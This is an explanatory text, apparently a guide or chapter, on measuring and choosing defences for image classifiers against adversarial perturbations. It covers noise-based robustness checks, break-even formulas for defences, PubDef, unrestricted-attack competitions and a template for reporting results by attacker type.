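In this one direction, the noise therefore has a standard deviation of σ however many pixels the image has. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ). Solving for the distance gives

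d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the nearest error is 0.23 away.

The noise is much longer, since it spreads over all n directions and has a typical length of σ√n. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, so with σ = 0.1 this length is 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39. One in a hundred noisy copies, at a distance of about 39 from the original, is misclassified, but an attacker who knows the right direction needs to move only 0.23, about 170 times less. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the noise has a length of 5.54, about 24 times the distance the attacker needs.

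The change can be very faint. If the boundary depends equally on all 150,528 values, the attacker needs to change each one by only 0.23 / 388 ≈ 0.0006, or about 0.15 of a brightness step. A limit of 4/255 allows 26 times as much. If the boundary depended on a single value, the attacker would have to change that value by 59 steps, which exceeds the limit.

The formula also shows why robustness is hard to achieve. If a developer reduces the error rate in noise ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, Φ⁻¹(μ) becomes about −4.75 and the distance only doubles, to 0.48.

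### How far the half-space assumption holds

Real decision boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes 1% errors and used an iterated attack to look for the nearest error. Most images were close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted.

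The prediction can be far off for a single image. In one ImageNet example, the classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at distance 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

A boundary can also be much further away and give the same error rate in noise. When σ = 0.1, the length of the noise on a CIFAR-10 image is nearly constant, with a mean of 5.54 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. A model that classifies everything within a distance of 5.7 correctly and everything beyond it wrongly would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies, but its nearest error would be at 5.7 instead of 0.23. The error rate in noise therefore does not strictly determine how robust a model is at the clean image.

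By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error region. For a given noise level σ, the only way to raise this limit is to reduce μ, the error rate in noise. In the imagined model, a typical noisy copy is at 5.54 and the boundary is at 5.7, so the gap is 0.16, which is within the limit of 0.23.

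Ford and colleagues use this link as a quick check on defences. They tested several that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so their developers could have found the weakness early with a noise test. The check can also wrongly flag a robust defence. The digit network by Madry and colleagues resists small l_∞ perturbations but is no better in noise, and Ford and colleagues attribute this to a violation of the half-space assumption.

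Perturbations may be small for reasons other than test error. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that even an untrained convolutional network with random parameters usually changes its answer after one short gradient step. The required distance is on the order of ‖x‖/√n, where ‖x‖ is the l_2 length of the image and n is its number of pixel values. This equals the image's root-mean-square brightness, which is about 0.5 for a typical picture with an l_2 length of about 194. The proof leaves out a constant factor, so 0.5 is only a rough scale. It also covers only networks that choose between two categories, have a fixed number of layers that widen little, and use smooth activation functions. An untrained network has learned no misleading patterns from data, so such patterns cannot fully explain why perturbations are small.

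### Other norms and other attacks

Robust accuracy under one norm is, by itself, weak evidence of robustness under another, because each limit can allow perturbations that the other excludes. An l_∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, which gives an l_2 size of up to 1.74. That exceeds RobustBench's usual l_2 limit of 0.5, under which an attacker can instead change a single value by 127 steps.

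Gilmer and colleagues report that other researchers broke Madry and colleagues' digit defence with perturbations that were small in other norms. *Auto-ART* takes ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, with l_∞ scores of 43.21% to 70.69%, and also tests them under l_2 and l_1. The l_1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The paper claims that testing with several norms exposes failures that testing with one norm misses. An evaluator should therefore run at least one attack under a norm that the developers did not use in training.

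Attacks with no norm limit can undo the benefit completely, as background changes did for the digit defence of Madry and colleagues. A white-box score at 4/255 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the harasser's success, because the harasser knows less than the attacker in the test but can make much larger changes.

### Fog, blur and other corruptions

Corruptions such as blur, fog and noise are a useful test because they require no attack algorithm. The standard benchmark applies 15 kinds at five levels of severity. The 2025 list from Ecosyste.ms includes the average accuracy of several CIFAR-10 models on this benchmark. Two of the models below used adversarial training under the l_∞ norm, and the last used AugMix, an augmentation method without worst-case perturbations.

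| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% | 73.46% |
| WideResNet-34-10, l_∞ training | 88.71% | 57.81% | 80.12% |
| WideResNet-70-16, l_∞ training | 92.23% | 66.56% | 82.82% |
| WideResNet-40-2, AugMix | 95.08% | not listed | 88.82% |

Bounded training seems to help on average, but the models also differ in size and training data. AugMix helped more and did not lower clean accuracy. The norm used in training may also matter. A WideResNet-70-16 from the same paper as the one in the table, but trained under the l_2 norm, reached 88.23%.

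The average hides large losses on some corruptions. In the project's example with the heaviest fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of 1,000 images correctly, while three networks with adversarial training scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Severely reduced contrast causes a similar loss. Ford and colleagues list a fall in accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under reduced contrast, but the published reply to Ilyas and colleagues attributes the same fall to fog.

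Adversarial training may make a network worse at classifying foggy images because it teaches the network to ignore faint differences, and fog makes important differences faint. If an object is 50 brightness steps darker than its background and fog reduces the contrast to a tenth, the difference shrinks to 5 steps. An attacker in training could change any pixel by up to 8 steps, so the network has learned not to rely on differences that small.

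File formats can affect this test too. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images. It classified 57% of test images correctly when they added heavy noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the published versions of the same test images, which are compressed JPEG files.

Corruption scores also don't replace a test on new photographs. Adversarial training did not improve ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A, where the difficulty comes from real scenes rather than added effects.

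### Models that ignore changes that matter

Robust accuracy is calculated on the assumption that no permitted change alters the true label. If a change does alter it, a model can fail in the opposite way, by keeping its answer when it should change it, which researchers call excessive invariance. The formula for robust accuracy rewards this failure because it compares every answer inside the ball with the label of the original image.

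Suppose a handwritten 7 differs from a 1 only in its top bar, which is made of ten fully bright pixels. Erasing the bar changes each pixel's value from 1 to 0, so the perturbation's l_2 size is √10 ≈ 3.2. If a model is robust on the 7 within a limit of 3.2, it still classifies the image as a 7 after the bar is erased, although the image now shows a 1. A certificate of robustness within that limit would prove that the model makes this mistake.

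The distance between categories sets a strict upper limit on ε. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, the point halfway between them is D/2 from each. A model can give that point only one label, so it cannot be robust on both images when ε is D/2 or more. For the 7 and the 1, D/2 is about 1.6. People may change their label at an even smaller distance, so an ε below D/2 may still be too large.

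Resistance to small changes does not make a model sort images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* draws this conclusion in its title, after work with four robust ImageNet models and 17 more from RobustBench. An evaluator can test for excessive invariance directly:

1. Take correctly classified images and find the nearest image of another category for each.
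2. Move each image towards its neighbour until it reaches the limit ε.
3. Ask several people to label the results without showing them the originals.
4. Among the images to which most people now give a new label, count those for which the model keeps the old one.

If people give 50 of 1,000 perturbed images a different label and the model keeps the old label on 45 of them, those 45 answers count as correct in the ordinary robustness score. A smaller ε would remove some of these cases. For the rest, the evaluator has to replace the original label with the one people now give.

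## Choosing benchmarks and defences

When classifiers are tested against several attackers, the model with the lowest error rate against one may not have the lowest against another. A defended model may resist perturbations much better than an undefended one but make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Choosing between them requires estimating how often each attack will happen and how much harm each kind of error does.

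### The break-even share of attacks

Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, and let attacked error be a model's error rate on those inputs. The overall error rate is then

(1 − p) × clean error + p × attacked error.

Replacing an undefended model with a defended one adds some clean error, Δc, and removes some attacked error, Δa. The two models are equally good when (1 − p) × Δc = p × Δa, which gives

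p = Δc / (Δc + Δa).

Suppose the undefended model has a clean error of 5% and an attacked error of 100%, while the defended model has 13% and 45%. The defence then adds 8 points of clean error (Δc) and removes 55 points of attacked error (Δa), so it breaks even when attacks make up 8 / 63, or about 13%, of inputs. If attacks make up only 1% of inputs, the undefended model misclassifies about 6% of all inputs and the defended one about 13%.

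If an error caused by an attacker does w times as much harm as an ordinary one, Δa in the formula becomes w × Δa. With w = 10, the break-even share falls to 8 / 558, or 1.4%. Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email is worse than receiving spam. If the extra clean errors are all lost emails, each twice as harmful as a delivered spam message, w is 0.5 and the break-even share rises to about 23%.

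Raff and colleagues use the rule z = p × A, a special case of the break-even formula. They also add the cost of building the robust model, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing to train. In the example above, if 20% of inputs are attacks, the defended model makes 0.2 × 55 − 0.8 × 8 = 4.6 fewer errors per 100 inputs. If each error costs $1 and the defence costs $46,000, the defence pays for itself after a million inputs.

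Under the repeated test set attack, the defended model is worse than the undefended one at every value of p, because it makes more errors on ordinary inputs and slightly more under attack. An attacker who makes 10,000 submissions and keeps resubmitting the first input the model misclassifies causes errors in 99.81% of them against the undefended model and 99.93% against the defended one. If the attacker loses an account at each failure, they lose an average of 19 accounts before the first success against the undefended model and about 7 against the defended one.

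This result assumes that the defence also raises the error rate on the inputs this attacker would submit. That may not hold for a malware detector if its extra errors are all harmless files flagged as malicious.

### When attackers respond to the defence

The break-even formula treats p as fixed, but a defence can change how many attacks arrive. Suppose a service receives 100,000 ordinary inputs a day and 5,000 attackers each want one success. They all succeed on the first try against the undefended model, but each try against the defended model works 45% of the time. If the tries are independent and the attackers keep going until they succeed, they send about 11,100 inputs and all 5,000 still succeed, while the defence causes 8,000 extra errors on ordinary inputs. The defence helps only if the service limits the number of tries or penalises failed tries enough that some attackers give up.

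Attackers can also change methods. When 20% of inputs were attacked by perturbation, the defended model was clearly better. Suppose half of those attackers switch to repeating a natural error. For every 100 inputs, the defence then removes only about 5.5 errors on attacked inputs but still adds 6.4 on clean ones, so the undefended model is better.

A successful defence may drive attackers away. The evaluator would then measure a low p and might conclude that the defence was unnecessary. Comparing attack rates before and after the defence is introduced helps prevent this mistake.

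### A published break-even of 7.1%

The break-even of 7.1% that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce is for a defence called adversarial logit pairing. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) train a network on perturbed images and also reward it for giving an image and its perturbed copy similar logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The chart compares this network under a ten-step attack with an undefended network and one that had ordinary adversarial training.

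The network with ordinary adversarial training was not the best choice at any share of attacks, although it beat the logit-pairing network on clean inputs and the undefended network under attack. The earlier example shows the same pattern if we add a third model with a clean error of 11% and an attacked error of 90%. This model beats the undefended one only when attacks exceed 37.5% of inputs, but the original defended model beats both once attacks exceed about 13%. A compromise between two models can therefore be worse than at least one of them at every share of attacks.

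The 7.1% also depends on a disputed measurement. Kannan and colleagues reported that the defence raised accuracy on ImageNet from 0.7% to 27.9% under white-box targeted attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255. Given that gain, a break-even of 7.1% implies a loss of about 2.1 points of clean accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, retested the published models and found an accuracy of 0.6% under attack. The defence made errors slower to find but did not remove them. Raising the number of attack steps from the default of 20 to 100 in the defence's own evaluation code already reduced accuracy significantly, and the final attack in the retest used up to 1,000 steps.

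If the defended network is 0.6% accurate under attack and the undefended one 0%, the same loss of clean accuracy is worthwhile only if attacks make up more than about 78% of inputs. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their own figures came from different, unreleased models. An evaluator can't use a break-even share based on models that nobody else can test, and should recalculate it whenever the attack improves.

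### Defences against transfer from public models

A defender who can keep a model's parameters secret may need protection only from transferred perturbations. One approach is ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbations computed on other models to the training data. According to Kannan and colleagues, all ten top defence teams in a 2017 competition used it, and an ImageNet network trained this way had a reported accuracy of 66.6% under transfer attacks. Its accuracy fell to 47.1% when they attacked it with perturbations computed on their own logit-pairing network. The original tests had used surrogates with at most one or two steps of adversarial training, which may explain why they did not reveal this weakness. Against a white-box attacker, the network's accuracy was 1.3%.

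*PubDef* develops the same idea for a more precisely defined attacker. This attacker can compute perturbations on any public model for the same task, but cannot train a model or search for errors with repeated queries. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the public models by their training: ordinary, adversarial under the l_∞ norm, adversarial under the l_2 norm, or training against corruptions such as blur.
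2. Choose one model from each group.
3. Compute perturbations of the training images on these models once, in advance.
4. Train the new network on the ordinary images and the stored perturbed ones.

The team tested the result with 264 combinations of 11 attack methods and 24 public models, and reported accuracy under the most successful combination. Each pair of figures in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack. The last two columns show the results of applying the break-even formula to these figures, with no defence as the baseline.

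| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | PubDef | Break-even, adversarial training | Break-even, PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% | 13.8% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 27.9% | 9.4% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% | 32.5% | 2.8% |

PubDef does better than adversarial training in every comparison and takes about half as long to train. However, its break-even shares may be somewhat too low. Transfer attacks rarely fool a network on every image, so the undefended networks' three scores of 0.0% suggest that some public models were very similar to those networks. If an undefended ImageNet network kept 20% accuracy under attack, PubDef's break-even share would rise from 2.8% to 4.0%.

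The defence also works against attacks it was not trained on. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on only four of the 264 combinations, and its accuracy was 90.3% under those four and 88.6% under the most successful of all 264. On ImageNet, the drop was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%. The variety of the source models matters more than their number. Leaving out the model trained against corruptions reduced accuracy under attack by 31.7%, while using all 24 models instead of four raised it by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

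PubDef gives no protection if the model's weights leak, since a white-box attack reduces its accuracy to 0%. It is also weak against query-based attacks: after 1,000 queries by the Square Attack, its CIFAR-10 network had 8.8% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained one. Adding random noise to each query raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack to 79.8% but lowered its clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removes much of its advantage over adversarial training. An attacker can also reduce the noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers.

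This defence suits a filter facing the harasser, who gets few tries and relies on public models, as long as the alterations stay small. *PubDef* tests only perturbations with an l_∞ limit, so a cropped picture could still get through. Its results date from 2023, so the evaluator should repeat the test before relying on them, using OPS or a stronger attack, public models released since then, and a surrogate trained privately.

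### Defences for other attackers

Adversarial training remains the usual defence when an attacker might obtain the model and has to keep the perturbation small. It takes much more computation than ordinary training because each training step includes an attack. Kannan and colleagues estimate that it takes the normal training time multiplied by the number of attack steps, and their ImageNet training took about six days on 53 processors. Adversarial training now reduces clean accuracy less than it used to on easy tasks. By the break-even formula, the 2025 RobustBench leader on CIFAR-10 beats the listed ordinary network once attacks exceed about 1.5% of inputs. But the leader is also a much larger network, so some of its clean accuracy probably comes from its size. A fairer comparison would use an undefended network of the same size, trained on the same data.

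The most useful measures against the troll, who can submit any prohibited picture, are a lower miss rate and human review. Suppose the filter misses 2% of prohibited pictures, and reviewers who check every upload from new accounts catch 80% of those misses. The combined miss rate is 0.4%, so the troll loses 249 accounts on average before a picture gets through, instead of 49. If new accounts upload 20,000 pictures a day and each check takes five seconds, the reviewers need about 28 hours of work a day. Reports from users take less staff time but come after somebody has seen the picture. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that such reports may make a weak classifier usable.

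The memorization defence, account bans and detectors of repeated queries can make repeated attempts less useful.

Some attacks are easier to stop outside the classifier. A voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command, so that hidden commands don't go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues also cite the iPhone's face recognition, which combines a normal picture with a depth map and a heat map. A printed photograph has no depth, however well it matches the owner's face. Attackers have still managed to fool the system.

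The evaluator can apply the break-even formula to an added check, such as a sensor. If the sensor stops 90% of the attacks that fool the classifier and wrongly rejects 1% of legitimate users, it is worth adding once attacks exceed about 1% of attempts. The evaluator has to measure the 90% on inputs that already fool the classifier, because the same disguise may fool the sensor too.

### How benchmarks steer research

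A benchmark with bounded perturbations needs no new labels, and researchers can rank defences by its single score. Gilmer and colleagues think clear, measurable rules helped produce the large number of papers on the subject. These rules also give teams a reason to improve the score even when the defence doesn't help against attackers who ignore the perturbation limit.

Replacing the norm with a better automatic measure of similarity is difficult. Gilmer and colleagues point out that some of the best current measures use neural networks, which are what the measure would be testing for errors. An attacker could then exploit a mistake in the measure as well as one in the classifier.

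Testing on types of alteration left out of training, as Gilmer and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem and needs no new labels, because a handwritten 7 with a line across it is still a 7. Leaving some types out is essential, because a high score on a familiar distortion may show only that the network was trained on it. For example, networks trained on the distorted text of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, learned to read it better than people do.

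### Two contests without a norm limit

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that clearly showed either a bird or a bicycle. An image counted only if several people all agreed on what it showed. The defender's model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers had access to the model's code and parameters, and a single confident mistake counted as a successful attack.

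The rules required models to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly, so that they could not abstain on everything. A defence also had to withstand every successful attack image from earlier rounds. Half of the prize money was for the first defence to survive 90 days after the organisers offered a prize for breaking it, and the other half was for attackers.

The 2018 proposal opened only a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two used queries to search for pixel changes, and the third rotated and shifted the image. Brown and colleagues planned to start the main contest once researchers could reliably defend against these attacks. There seems to be no public record of a defence winning the prize.

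The proposed contest was a much better test of security than robust accuracy, but less useful for measuring gradual progress. A defence that made errors ten times harder to find would still lose after one mistake, just like a useless defence. Teams could have compared how long their defences survived, but survival time also depends on how many skilled attackers are trying.

Three years later, a competition on ImageNet removed the norm limit but tested only attackers. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports that around a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions. The organisers chose 15,000 photographs that their target models classified correctly, and teams altered them to cause errors in models they could not see. In the first two stages, the score was the attack success rate multiplied by two automatic ratings, one for how natural the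 images looked and one for how closely they resembled the originals. In the final stage, five people judged whether each successful image still showed the same thing and how good it looked. With 5,000 photographs, each team's images could need as many as 25,000 judgements on each question.

The organisers used the similarity rating to stop teams from submitting public images already known to fool classifiers, which they considered meaningless for their competition. Although they had removed the norm limit, they still excluded the attacker who simply finds a natural error.

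The winning team also used bounded perturbations. It combined momentum and input variation on eight surrogates, tried l_∞ limits from 4 to 64 brightness steps, and used eight more models to choose the smallest limit likely to work on each image. A small perturbation is a sensible choice if the score rewards images that stay close to their originals, even when the rules allow much larger ones.

The top five teams' results also show how automatic ratings can differ from human ones. Dividing the second-stage score by the success rate gives the combined rating for appearance.

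| Team | Success rate, second stage | Automatic rating for appearance | Final score from human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 82.76% | 0.91 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 76.04% | 0.75 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 76.6% | 0.83 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 80.0% | 0.83 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 80.0% | 0.70 | 1,805 |

GoodAdv had the second-lowest automatic rating of the five but came second in the final, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the good visual quality of its images. The final used new photographs, and teams could have changed their methods, so the comparison is not exact. Still, an evaluator who replaces human judges with an automatic rating should first check that the two agree on a sample.

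### The argument over toy problems

Researchers can accept that bounded perturbations are unrealistic and still defend studying them as basic research. In a note added to the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow argues that this work can reveal fundamental strengths and weaknesses of neural networks, and that this knowledge may later help security. His co-authors do not object to such research, but they want researchers to present it as a contribution to machine learning instead of claiming that it protects real systems.

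Rando, Zhang and colleagues reply to the optimistic version of this argument in their 2025 paper *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They write that even robustness to l_p perturbations, which they call a toy problem, remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that many evaluations still lack rigour. They argue that research on large language models now faces problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

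Their example is machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of training data from a model. For a small classifier, success was defined exactly, as making the model indistinguishable from one that never saw a particular training example. Developers of language models may instead want to remove all knowledge of a dangerous topic while keeping related knowledge. Nobody can list every training example that contributed to that knowledge, and training a second model without them for comparison would be extremely expensive. Owners of closed models also update them without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat a test.

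Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that research has become harder because it finally addresses real threats. They accept that demonstrating an attack on a poorly defined problem is valuable when the harm is clear. But for scientific understanding, they recommend studying narrower, formally defined problems, and cite bounded perturbations as a good example. They see little hope for progress on broader problems if researchers can't make progress on these.

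It is fair to call the bounded-perturbation problem unsolved, but its rules have stayed the same, so researchers can at least measure the slow rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Madry and colleagues' digit classifier failed on altered backgrounds, so there is little reason to expect that solving this toy problem will solve the real one.

An evaluator can use a bounded benchmark to compare versions of a model with little effort and notice when an update makes the model worse. The decision to deploy the model should depend on tests that match the attackers it is likely to face, even if those tests need human judges and don't produce a convenient ranking.

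### A reporting template

A report can give each attacker's results in a separate row, so that readers can apply their own estimates of how often each attack will happen. The figures below, for the social network's filter, are invented. The first four rows show how many prohibited pictures get through, and the last shows how many answers are correct.

| Attacker | Assumption | Test | Result | Remaining doubt |
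|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submits any prohibited picture | Loses an account at each blocked upload | 5,000 new pictures at random, and 500 that fool a public model | 2% of the random pictures get through, and 20% of the others | Another surrogate may find better pictures |
| Alters one picture by hand | Gets ten tries, and the content must stay recognisable | Crops, lines and new backgrounds on 1,000 blocked pictures | 60% get through at least once | Untested kinds of alteration |
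| Transfers a perturbation | Has public models and one upload | Strongest known attack on five surrogates, up to 16/255, with a noise control | 37.5% get through, compared with 5% for random noise | Private surrogates and newer attacks |
| Searches with queries | Sees only whether the post appears, and can afford 80 blocked uploads | Ordinary and stealthy label-based attacks with all protections on | 30% get through | Attacks better adapted to the detector |
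| Knows the whole model | Can change each pixel by up to 8/255 | AutoAttack and an attack designed for this filter | 48% robust accuracy | A stronger attack could lower the figure, and larger changes remain untested |
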